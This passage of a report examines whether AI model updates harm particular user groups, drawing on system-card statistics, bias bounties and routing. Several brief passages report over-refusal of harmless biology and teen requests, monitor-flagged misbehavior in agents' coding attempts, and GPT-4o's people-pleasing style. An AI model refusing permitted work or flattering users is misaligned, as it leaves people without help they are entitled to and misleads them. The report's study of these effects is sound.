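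For the image services, they used an algorithm to group similar pictures on which the old and new versions differed, then named each group and checked that the name fitted. They also defined some groups by hand. This gave 113 groups, such as black-and-white photographs, and they tested each for a change in accuracy, with a Bonferroni correction. Accuracy fell significantly in 63 groups, and by more than five points in 52 of those.

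Google's service improved by 0.7 points overall after an update, but its accuracy at detecting stop signs fell by more than 60 points. It also became worse at detecting people, by 20.8 points when they were skiing or snowboarding, 40.9 when they were playing baseball, and 17.7 when the photograph was black and white. A newspaper using the service to search its archive could have lost many old photographs from its results after the update.

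Eyuboglu and colleagues describe all 63 losses as cases in which the overall result improved. But EveryPixel's overall accuracy fell by 0.5 points, so any of the 63 that came from EveryPixel do not fit that description. Since the algorithm used the models' errors to form the groups, it may also have exaggerated some losses by picking up noise. A 60-point drop is too large to be noise, but it may not mean that the model got worse. Each service's tags had to be translated into the dataset's categories, so if Google had started to use a different word for stop signs, a correct tag could have counted as an error.

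The language models answered 4,470 questions and were scored on how many words each answer shared with a correct one. OpenAI's update to GPT-3 raised the average score by 3.8 points, improving 21.2% of the answers and worsening 14%. The score rose 15 points on geography questions and fell 5 points on basketball questions. Across the three language models, there were 11 drops in a topic's score. None was statistically significant, and some topics had only about 50 questions.

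These groups, like those in the compression study, are groups of images, sorted by subject or kind of picture. They correspond to groups of users only if certain people depend on those images, as an archivist depends on black-and-white photographs.

### How often updates harm a group

These cases show that an update can raise the average and still cause a large loss for some group. They can't show how often this happens, because they aren't a random sample. Researchers and auditors tend to test systems they already suspect, and harmful updates make more interesting papers than harmless ones, so published cases probably overstate the problem.

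Unpublished results bias the record in the other direction. The Home Office received NPL's first findings about the police face search in March 2024 but did not publish the report until December 2025, according to another answer headed *Police* (Jones, 2026). The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only the week before publication, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing. A company with no duty to publish could keep such a result private indefinitely.

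The six commercial services come closest to an ordinary sample, since the researchers could use whatever the databases had stored. But with only six updates, even if every one had harmed a group, the true share of harmful updates could be as low as about 61%, because at that rate all six would be harmful roughly 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

The share of updates that harm some group also depends on how one defines a group and a loss. Most updates make a model worse on at least one of 113 kinds of picture, but comparing only men and women reveals far fewer losses. The same update may harm Hindi speakers if one counts newly wrong answers, yet help them if one uses their average score.

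To estimate how often updates harm a group, researchers would have to fix the groups, the measure and the margin, then test every update that several companies released over some period. If 20 of 100 updates failed, a rough 95% interval for the true share would run from 12% to 28%. Outsiders can rarely do this on their own because they need answers from the old model, and once a company has retired it, they can use only the answers that somebody saved.

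## What AI laboratories report at release

A laboratory that releases a new model still has the old one, so it can compare the two, which outsiders usually can't. It reports its tests in a system card, a document that accompanies the release. To judge from the card whether an update left a group of users worse off, readers need each group's scores for both models on the same items, with confidence intervals. They also need to know which losses the laboratory found and what margin it set beforehand.

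The table shows which of these things appear in three OpenAI cards: *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

| | May | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of users | Male and female names | Under-18s | Under-18s |
| Previous model's scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intervals | Mentioned for the name test, not printed | Not in the tables of scores | Printed for jailbreak tests |
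| Margin for losses | No | No | No |
| Losses named | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI sets thresholds in advance for dangerous capabilities. In the September card, for example, the threshold on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols is 54%, the score of scientists at the 80th percentile. OpenAI sets no comparable limit on how much worse a model may become for teenagers.

### The same request under different names

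OpenAI's name test, which it calls the first-person fairness evaluation, checks whether a chatbot answers people differently because of their names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the version in use that March:

1. A user gives a name that is more common among men, such as Brian, or among women, such as Ashley, and the model greets the user by name.
2. The user makes a request, such as asking for a fairytale.
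3. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rates whether the answers to the two kinds of name differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype.
4. OpenAI combines the results for more than 600 prompts and divides by ten.

OpenAI divides the bias score by ten to estimate bias in normal use, because it considers the test prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones. It chose prompts that often led another of its models, GPT-4o-mini, to stereotype. A newer model may stereotype in response to other prompts, which this test would miss, and the factor of ten may not be right for every model.

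GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well as GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Thinking, or slightly better. In May, OpenAI reported scores of 0.0072 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.0101 for its replacement, GPT-5.5 Instant (lower is better). The newer model's score was 40% higher, but OpenAI concluded that the difference was not statistically meaningful because the confidence intervals overlapped.

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to test for a difference. If two scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at 2.8. A paired comparison could be more sensitive, since both models answered the same prompts. Treating the undivided scores, 7.2% and 10.1%, as simple shares of 600 prompts gives a rough 95% interval for the change of −0.3 to +6.1 points. The data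 would then be compatible with no change or with stereotyping having almost doubled on these prompts.

Even a perfectly precise name test would not show whether an update left women or men worse off, because it measures only the difference between the answers the two groups get. If the old version of a health assistant gave both Brian and Ashley the right dose of a drug and the new version gave both the same wrong dose, the score would be zero before and after.

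The test also keeps the request the same, although men and women may ask about different things. An update that made the assistant less reliable on pregnancy would mainly harm women, but the test would miss this because Brian and Ashley would get the same poor answer. To find the harm, testers would have to compare the old and new models on the questions women ask.

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) introduced the method and covered names associated with different races as well as genders. It also compared the general quality of the answers and found no overall difference between groups. The version in the 2026 cards covers only gender and only stereotypes. If OpenAI also published each group's answer quality under the old and new models, readers could calculate the per-group change.

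OpenAI covered the name test in the April card for GPT-5.5 and again in July for GPT-5.6. The August card's table of contents has no section on bias, and the September card's chapters on safety, health and hallucinations do not include the test. OpenAI may have dropped it, or may run it only for some releases. Readers cannot use these cards to track the gender results from the spring through to Astra.

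### Teenagers

The August card introduced scores for users under 18. These scores measure how well a model follows OpenAI's stricter rules for teenagers on difficult cases drawn from real use. In ChatGPT, the release replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, last updated in June, with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives OpenAI's scores as percentages.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Change | GPT-5.6 Luna | Change |
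|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5 | 86.5 | +14.0 | 85.7 | +13.2 |
| Sexual content | 96.2 | 97.1 | +0.9 | 98.4 | +2.2 |
| Eating disorders | 63.5 | 80.8 | +17.3 | 81.0 | +17.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7 | 92.1 | −1.6 | 92.7 | −1.0 |
| Self-harm | 97.7 | 98.7 | +1.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |
| Gore | 83.2 | 87.2 | +4.0 | 86.7 | +3.5 |

This is close to a full test of an update, because it compares the old and new models on the same cases for a named group. The new model does slightly worse only on emotional reliance, which concerns users who become dependent on the chatbot.

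OpenAI adds that it observed "no statistically significant differences" from the GPT-5.5 versions. This seems inconsistent with a 17-point gain on eating disorders. Perhaps OpenAI meant only that none of the losses was significant. If it meant that none of the changes was significant, the test is too imprecise to detect a 17-point change and could also have missed a loss that large. The card doesn't give the number of cases or any intervals for these scores, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

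In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, again with the largest gains in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna did better than its predecessor in five categories but worse on self-harm, though OpenAI said that decline was not statistically significant.

These scores measure only whether the model avoids unsafe answers. A model that refused every request from a teenager would score very well but couldn't help with homework. OpenAI warns elsewhere in the card that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. To show that an update served teenagers better, OpenAI would also have to report how often each model helped them with harmless requests.

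OpenAI ran Astra's test with the stricter rules it applies to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. The scores therefore also leave out teenagers whom ChatGPT misclassifies as adults. They don't cover adults misclassified as teenagers either, who would lose access to some answers if an update made the rules for minors stricter.

### A Pareto improvement that leaves some users worse off

OpenAI calls Astra "a Pareto improvement" in how it handles harmful and harmless requests. On OpenAI's tests, Astra responded safely to harmful requests more often than earlier models and refused fewer harmless ones. The claim covers two metrics, each averaged over many kinds of request, so it could be true even if some groups of users were worse off.

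Later in the same card, one group does lose. OpenAI tested how the models respond to questions about biology, including harmless ones that a student or a nurse might ask:

| Biology requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe responses | 94.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Dual use: safe responses | 91.1% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 96.2% |
| Harmless: not needlessly refused | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |

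Needless refusals rose from 1.1% under GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.2% under Astra, and GPT-6 Sol refused 3.6% of the harmless requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found a larger increase in an outside test. GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 99% of harmless requests, while Astra, with its safeguards on, allowed 95.3%. People who ask legitimate questions about biology therefore get more needless refusals, although users in general get fewer.

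OpenAI acknowledges this loss, calling it a slight regression alongside "a substantially improved safety bar". The trade may well be a reasonable exception to the rule that no group should be worse off. Unsafe responses to the most dangerous biology requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, and a single such response could do far more harm than many needless refusals. But the summary mentions the Pareto improvement and leaves out this exception.

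The same update can affect computer security specialists differently depending on their access. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue program relaxes some refusals for vetted people who defend computer systems. The table shows how often the models completed two kinds of security task with and without the program.

| Task | Standard access: GPT-5.6 Sol → Astra | Daybreak Blue: GPT-5.6 Sol → Astra |
|---|---|---|
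| Demonstrating that a flaw can be exploited | 5% → 2.4% | 90% → 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test defenses | 8% → 7.4% | 66% → 76.9% |

Vetted users gained on both tasks, while everyone else got slightly less help. OpenAI wants most people's requests for such work to fail, so the lower scores under standard access are partly intended. But a legitimate defender who hasn't been vetted still gets less help from Astra than from its predecessor, even though Astra is much better at the work.

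Anthropic also gives different users different versions of one model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of the same underlying model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Tests of the underlying model alone would therefore not show how well either version serves biologists or security specialists. Testers would need to compare each version separately with the one these people used before.

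Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces a later model and compares it with Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, using results obtained with safeguards switched on unless otherwise noted. These results are closer to what users experience than those from OpenAI's main tests of disallowed content, which leave out the safeguards outside the model. The announcement's scores cover kinds of work, such as using a computer, controlling a simulated robot and reading charts, so they are informative about a group of users only if its members do that kind of work.

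### What "comparable" can hide

OpenAI uses significance tests to decide which losses to highlight. In the May card, it used an exact McNemar test to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant on eight kinds of disallowed content. It marked the losses on gore and sexual content as significant and called the other six results "comparable". The comparison covered categories of request rather than groups of users, but under the same method, OpenAI would report a loss for Swahili speakers only if it were statistically significant.

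The score for hate fell by 7.7 points, more than the significant 5.1-point fall for sexual content, and the score for extremism fell by 5.7 points. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but the extremism scores in the May and August cards are all multiples of 1/53, which suggests there were 53 extremism prompts. If so, GPT-5.3 Instant handled all of them safely and GPT-5.5 Instant failed three.

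With three changed answers, the test could not have found a significant loss. If each changed answer is equally likely to go either way, all three will go the same way 25% of the time. Even five answers all changing the same way would give a P value of 0.063, so a loss must be at least six prompts, or 11 points on a test of 53, to be significant. A ten-point loss on extremism would therefore count as "comparable" no matter what the models did on the other prompts.

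OpenAI tested both older models again for the August card, which provides an unusual chance to check these verdicts. The table shows how five scores changed from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant, according to each card.

| Test | May card | Change | August card | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 86.7 → 70.3 | −16.4 | 81.2 → 60.4 | −20.8 |
| Sexual content | 85.7 → 80.6 | −5.1 | 88.8 → 83.6 | −5.2 |
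| Hate | 90.4 → 82.7 | −7.7 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Extremism | 100.0 → 94.3 | −5.7 | 94.3 → 92.5 | −1.8 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 92.4 → 91.3 | −1.1 | 81.6 → 83.9 | +2.3 |

The two losses that OpenAI had marked as significant appeared again at about the same size. The loss on hate disappeared, and the one on extremism shrank to a single prompt. In this case the significance test separated lasting losses from doubtful ones quite well, though the loss on hate might also have disappeared because the evaluation became easier.

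The scores are less stable than the changes between models. The original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 82.7 out of 100 for hate in May and 100 in August. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. Comparing the old model's May score with GPT-5.6 Sol's August score would show a gain of 15.5 points, but within the August card, Sol scores 1.8 points lower than the old model. Avoiding this error requires retesting the old model at each release, as OpenAI does.

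### Small losses over several updates

Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a gradual decline. OpenAI also tests requests that combine text with pictures. In the August card, the share of safe responses to hateful requests of this kind fell with every version:

| GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.6% |

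OpenAI said the last step showed no statistically significant difference, and in May it had said much the same about the first. But overall, unsafe responses rose from 0.2% to 1.4%. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on this category too, but that the difference was again not statistically significant.

The pattern might still be due to chance. Five scores in random order fall at every step one time in 120. The August card has 15 rows that include all five models, so the chance of an unbroken decline in at least one of them is about one in eight. Comparing GPT-5.3 Instant directly with Astra on the same prompts would be a better test, because the accumulated loss would be larger than the loss at any one step.

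Whether an update looks better or worse can also depend on which older model it is compared with. In simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe responses 90.1% of the time. This was a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, but an improvement on the original GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 83.9%. The June update is the right comparison for ChatGPT users, since it is the version they had. OpenAI made that comparison, reported the drop, and released the model after seeing no increase in undesirable responses during live experiments. It promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

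Users can have different versions of a model under the same name. In August, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex, its programming tool. A later card that compares a new model with "GPT-5.6 Sol" may therefore describe the change for only one of these groups of users.

### Health scores without languages

OpenAI's health results would matter most to the developers of an assistant like the one in the running example. OpenAI tests its models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, and on harder and more specialized versions of it. Graders check each answer against criteria written for that conversation. The system cards compare the new model's average score with those of earlier models but do not give separate scores for each language, so they do not show whether an update helped or harmed Swahili speakers.

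OpenAI does report some drops in average scores. GPT-6 Sol scored 53.2 on HealthBench, down from 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its score on the hard version fell by three points. OpenAI attributes this to the new model's answers, which were about 45% shorter on average and so covered fewer of the details that graders look for. Some people would prefer the shorter answers, but a patient who needed one of the missing details would be worse off.

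Developers could also test for harm by sorting conversations by how much the user says in the first message. According to OpenAI, requests for additional information are much less common in GPT-5.4's responses than in GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.4's answers are more precise when the user has given enough context, but weaker when something important may be missing. An update like this could help people who describe their symptoms fully and harm those who write a few words in a second language.

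The August card's results can be compared by subscription plan, although the card doesn't label them that way. OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers GPT-5.6 Sol, while people on free accounts and the cheaper Go plan got a new default model, apparently the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. On a version of HealthBench for clinicians, the old GPT-5.5 Instant had scored 38.4, while Luna scored 44.1 and Sol 54.0. If free and Go users did get Luna, both groups received a model that scored higher on this test than their old one, but people who had previously used the same model now had models that scored 9.9 points apart.

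Published scores can also be wrong. On September 22, 19 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected its HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test. It listed the correction in the card's change log. If a laboratory published only a verdict such as "no group worse off", outsiders would have little chance of noticing a similar mistake.

### What the law requires

Few developers report much about how their models perform for different groups of users. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Anka Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 183 post-release evaluations. They found that developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on bias had declined over time. Academics, nonprofits and other outsiders covered differences in performance between groups more thoroughly, but they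 generally can't test an update before its release.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk AI system to describe, "when appropriate", its performance for the specific groups of people on whom it will be used. The provider's technical documentation for regulators must also cover accuracy for these groups. After an amendment in July 2026, these duties apply from December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

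Neither requirement obliges the provider to compare a new version's accuracy for each group with the old version's. The documentation must describe how a version relates to earlier ones and what the provider has changed, but the provider can do that without testing both versions on the same cases. If an update lowered accuracy for older applicants from 85% to 80%, the provider could correctly report 80% in the new documents without mentioning the drop.

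Providers have to keep the documentation for ten years, so a regulator could compare the files for two versions. The comparison would be reliable only if the provider had used the same test both times. OpenAI's hate scores from May and August show how misleading it could otherwise be. The public might not see either file.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. These do not require results for each group of users, so OpenAI and Anthropic can largely choose which groups their cards cover.

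### Four counts for each group

A laboratory could make its claims about groups checkable by publishing very little. For a test with right and wrong answers, four counts per group are enough. The health assistant's developers could print this table:

| Language | Both models right | Newly wrong | Newly right | Both models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5,390 | 210 | 490 | 910 |
| Spanish | 1,420 | 60 | 120 | 400 |
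| Hindi | 488 | 40 | 48 | 224 |
| Swahili | 100 | 20 | 12 | 68 |

Readers can use these numbers to calculate the old and new scores, the per-group change, its paired standard error and the result of McNemar's test. They can also apply their own margin. If a reader considers a loss of more than one point on health questions unacceptable, the English and Spanish results rule out such a loss. The Hindi results barely rule it out, with a lower bound of −0.9 from a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the Swahili results are inconclusive. Readers don't need to see the questions, so the developers can keep them secret and reuse them.

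If each model answers every question several times, or the grader gives marks out of ten, the developers would have to publish each group's average change and its standard error instead. They should also withhold or combine counts for groups so small that a reader might identify someone from the table.

OpenAI already has a way to collect such data from real use. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took users' conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had the new model write its own version of the last reply. For Astra, OpenAI did something similar with 54,218 of its employees' programming tasks, giving each one to both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor found serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

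If OpenAI sorted ordinary conversations by language and compared the replies in this way, it could measure the change on the questions each group asks. If 5% of the conversations in a sample as large as the one for Astra were in Swahili, there would be about 2,700 of them, slightly more than the 2,500 that the health assistant's developers would need to test that language with a two-point margin.

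Someone would still have to grade the replies, and the sample would leave out Swahili speakers who had switched to English or stopped using the product because it served them badly. The old model's earlier replies would also have shaped the conversations, so the new model might seem worse at continuing them than it would be in conversations it had handled from the start.

Readers cannot tell from counts published after a test whether the developers chose the groups before they saw the results. A laboratory that tracked 50 groups could report only the 20 that did best. To prevent this, it could publish its list of groups and its margins before testing a new model, then report every group on the list, including those with too few cases to draw a conclusion.

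## What can be done when a group loses

The health assistant's developers can certify the update for English, Spanish and Hindi, but not for Swahili. They have six options, some of which they can combine. The table assumes that the assistant answers 100,000 questions a week in the same mix of languages as the test.

| Option | Main cost | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more data | Three weeks to three months of grading | Swahili-speaking clinicians can mark the answers |
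| Repair the new model | Further training and a new test | The developers control the training or can fix the fault with instructions |
| Delay the release | 3,480 right answers a week in the other languages | The old model is safe enough to keep |
| Keep the old model for Swahili | Running and maintaining two models | The system can recognize Swahili questions |
| Let users choose | Two models, and some bad choices | Users can tell which model serves them better |
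| Release and disclose | Swahili speakers bear any loss | Always, but it is hard to justify if another option would work |

How much data the developers need depends on what the update did. If it lowered the score for Swahili speakers by four points, about 600 questions would be enough to detect the drop, and clinicians who mark 400 answers a week could grade both models' answers in three weeks. If the update did no harm, showing that any drop is smaller than two points would take 2,500 questions and three months of grading. Averaging ten answers per question would cut the 2,500 questions to 800, but that would produce 16,000 answers, too many to grade by hand.

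Delaying the release for those three months would mean about 45,000 fewer right answers for speakers of the other languages and, if the measured loss is real, about 1,000 more for Swahili speakers. The developers can avoid this tradeoff by releasing the new model in three languages and keeping the old one for Swahili while they collect data. They can do this without knowing whether the update harmed Swahili speakers, who would be no worse off than before with the old model.

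Repair takes longer and may not fully succeed. Bertran and colleagues tested group-referenced training on image classifiers and found that it reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. The developers would also have to test a repaired assistant on new Swahili questions, because a model adjusted until it passed the old ones might do no better on others.

Developers who release the update everywhere and disclose the result should tell the affected users directly. A nurse is more likely to see a message in Swahili inside the assistant than a line in an English system card. The message could say the new model may be less accurate in Swahili and that users should check drug doses elsewhere. Disclosure alone is easiest to defend when the old model is too dangerous to keep running, even for one group.

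### Sending a group's questions to a better model

Keeping the old model for Swahili is an example of routing, in which a system sends each case to one of several models. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, built a general method around this idea. A bias bounty rewards outsiders for finding groups that a model serves badly, much as software companies reward people who report security flaws. In their version:

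1. A participant submits a group and a model that should do better on it. The group must take the form of a rule that can tell, from the input alone, whether a case belongs to it.
2. The organizer compares the submitted model with the current system on held-out data, which the participant has not seen.
3. If the improvement is large enough, the organizer adds a rule to the top of a list. The system now sends cases from that group to the submitted model and handles all others as before.

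Participants have to submit a better model because some groups are hard for any model. Blurry photographs, for example, produce many errors that nobody can fix. After an update, the old model is already a better model for any group that lost, so an outsider who suspects a loss only has to describe the group.

The organizer judges a submission by the product of two numbers:

fall in overall error = group's share of cases × fall in the group's error

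For Swahili this is 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008, or 0.08 percentage points. The organizer sets a target, ε, and accepts a submission if the product on the held-out data is at least three-quarters of ε. With high probability, every accepted submission lowers the true overall error by at least ε/2, and since error can't fall below zero, the list has at most 2/ε rules.

This threshold favors large groups. With ε at 0.01, a patch for English speakers has to improve their score by 1.1 points, while one for Swahili speakers has to improve theirs by 37.5. Globus-Harris and colleagues also suggest paying participants in proportion to the fall in overall error, which caps the total payout. A participant would then earn 35 times as much for a four-point improvement in English as for the same improvement in Swahili.

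Lowering ε would help small groups, but the data requirements grow quickly. To guarantee correct decisions on U submissions, with a probability δ of any mistake, the organizer needs about

n = 65 × ln(2U/δ) / ε³

held-out cases. The logarithm means that accepting more submissions costs little, because participants learn only whether each one passed and so can't easily tailor their models to the held-out data. But with 1,000 submissions, δ at 5% and ε at 0.01, n is already about 690 million. Accepting the Swahili patch would require an ε of about 0.001, and n would be a thousand times larger. The formula covers the worst case, and developers who want to check a single patch can use an ordinary paired test on a few hundred questions.

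The result also depends on which questions the patch covers. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the new model is 14 points worse on drug doses and 6 points better on everything else, in every language. If the developers send all Swahili questions to the old model, the Swahili score stays at 60%. If they instead send all dose questions to the old model, whatever the language, the Swahili score rises to 63% and the overall average is 82.5%, compared with 80.8% when they route by language.

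### When a later patch harms an earlier group

Groups can overlap, so a patch for one may undo a patch for another. Suppose the developers send Swahili questions to the old model, and a participant then submits a specialist model for drug doses. The specialist is excellent in English but poor in Swahili. The table shows the number of right answers, and the column headings give the total number of questions.

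| Version | Latest rule | Swahili, doses (100) | Swahili, other (100) | All Swahili (200) | Doses, all languages (1,300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | New model for everyone | 46 | 66 | 112 | 792 |
| 1 | Old model for Swahili | 60 | 60 | 120 | 806 |
| 2 | Specialist for doses | 40 | 60 | 100 | 1,060 |
| 3 | Version 1 for Swahili | 60 | 60 | 120 | 1,080 |

The system follows the newest rule that applies, so version 2 sends Swahili questions about doses to the specialist. The specialist gives 254 more right answers about doses overall, but Swahili speakers get 20 fewer, which leaves them worse off than they were before any attempt to help them.

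To prevent this, each time the algorithm accepts a patch, it checks every group already on the list, comparing the group's error under the new version with its error under every earlier version. If an earlier version did clearly better, the algorithm adds a repair, a rule that sends the group's cases back to that version. Here it sends Swahili questions back to version 1. Adding the group's original patch again would not always be enough, because later versions may have reduced the group's error further.

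A repair can harm another group in turn, so the algorithm repeats the check until it finds no more losses. This can't go on forever, because each repair also lowers the overall error by at least ε/2 and counts toward the same limit of 2/ε rules. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each registered group's error then satisfies

error now ≤ lowest error under any earlier version + ε / group's share of cases

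The last term allows for uncertainty. With ε at 0.01, it is 1.4 points for English speakers but 50 points for Swahili speakers, so the guarantee hardly protects the smaller group.

The algorithm does not protect groups that nobody has registered. The researchers tried it on US census data, starting with a very simple model and adding patches for 11 demographic groups one by one. When they predicted incomes in Oregon, patches for young and middle-aged people noticeably raised the error for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, whose own patch came later. That group had only about 110 people in the held-out data, so part of the increase may have been chance. Once a group was registered, its error never rose. But the researchers measured this on the same data the algorithm used for its checks, so it is weaker evidence about new cases.

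The order of the patches also mattered. In a test of predicting employment in New York, two different orders produced almost the same overall error, but the final error for Black people differed by 6.5 points.

In a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, 83 students in 36 teams looked for groups and for models that did better on them. One of the most successful teams had 15 patches accepted and cut the overall error from 28.0% to 16.7%. The first two patches, for men and women, achieved all but 0.3 points of that reduction. Some of the other 13 still made a large difference to a small group. For people over 30 who worked without pay in a family business, about 0.2% of the data, the error fell from 22.6% to 14.5%. Teams that combined their own judgment with automatic searches did better than teams that relied on algorithms alone.

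A company also has to want to find problems and act on them. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, a 2025 overview of existing programs, reports concerns that companies have a conflict of interest when they run their own bounties and too little incentive to use what participants find.

### Where routing doesn't work

Routing by group works only if the system can recognize the group from the input. Swahili is easy to detect, but a typed question rarely reveals that the user is over seventy or speaks English as a second language. A system can instead use whichever model did better on similar cases, without identifying any group. *Pareto Deployments in Machine Learning*, a small hobby project by the GitHub user finite-sample (2025), tried this on census data. Replacing the old model outright made 368 previously correct answers wrong, and choosing between the models case by case reduced this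 to 15. The project's other router made no new errors, but that result is too good to rely on.

The loss must also be measurable. The bounty algorithm needs a score for each answer, so it can't settle a dispute over whether a new model is less kind. It also can't correct for unrepresentative data. If all the Swahili questions came from nurses, a patch could pass every check and still harm the patients who use the assistant.

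Finally, the developers have to maintain two models. When the recommended dose of a drug changes, they must make sure both models give the new dose. If they rent the old model from another company, that company may retire it. Swahili speakers also miss later improvements unless the developers keep testing new models for them. If the English score rises by two points at each of five updates while Swahili speakers stay on the old model, no group loses, but the gap between the two languages grows by ten points.

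### When different treatment is unlawful or unwelcome

The law sometimes forbids decisions that depend on a protected trait, even if they would be more accurate. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who sent men's and women's applications to different scoring models could break this rule, even if both sexes got more accurate scores. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice ended an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on statistics about their risks.

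Routing by language is usually easier to defend than routing by a guess about who is asking, because the system responds to the question itself. But language is closely tied to national origin, so developers should seek legal advice before giving speakers of some languages a different service, especially if the model decides who gets a job or a loan.

People may also object to treating groups differently even when it is lawful and accurate. The 2009 kidney equation in effect used one formula for Black patients and another for everyone else. A medical task force replaced it with a single equation, although the new one was less accurate for patients who were not Black. A hospital that routed patients between two AI models by race would face the same objections.

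To route users to different models by a hidden trait, developers must also ask about the trait or guess it. Some users would rather accept slightly worse answers than tell a health assistant their ethnicity. Developers can sometimes avoid needing the trait by routing on the feature of the question that causes the loss, such as a request for a drug dose. They can also offer both models to everyone and let users choose.

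### What happened to GPT-4o

OpenAI tried letting users choose their model in August 2025. It had removed GPT-4o, a popular older model, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and many users protested. It reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. But it restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports, so people with free accounts still could not choose it.

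On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model, and that they had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but kept the model available to software developers. A few days before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some people were making their own replacements.

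Once users can choose an old model, testers can easily identify those who prefer it by their choice, without inferring a trait. But testers can't use this group to decide whether to release an update. Its members are worse off by definition, so every update that disappointed anyone would fail. Testers need to define a group beforehand, such as people who mainly use the assistant for creative writing. They can then ask a sample of its members to compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

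The 0.1% figure also leaves out many people who may have lost something, such as free users who would have chosen GPT-4o, subscribers who never found the setting, and people who had already left. Even so, 0.1% of every 100 million daily users is 100,000 people. The share would probably have been larger if GPT-4o had remained the default, because many people never change a default.

Users may also prefer a model that serves them less well. The Decoder describes GPT-4o's style as people-pleasing. If a health assistant stops agreeing with its users' mistaken ideas about their symptoms, some will like it less even though its advice has improved. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy separately from satisfaction, and decide in advance what to do if one improves and the other declines.

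Letting users choose between the models works best for qualities they can judge for themselves, such as tone or length. A Swahili-speaking nurse can tell which assistant is friendlier, but she can't tell which one gives the right dose if she doesn't already know it. For accuracy, it is safer for the developers to test both models and make the better one the default.

A choice of models can also give people time to adjust. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that organizations whose work relies on an earlier model can turn on access to selected older ones "for a limited transition period". This helps a company that has to rewrite its instructions for a new model, but it only postpones the loss for people the new model serves worse.

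### Small losses that add up

If ten updates in a row each lower the Swahili score by just under two points, every one can pass a test with a two-point margin. Together they would lower the score from 60% to about 40%. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can occur when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem in medical AI. They simulated a program that detects a disease and measured its sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and healthy people it classifies correctly. They counted a new version as acceptable if it lost no more than five percentage points on either measure and improved on at least one.

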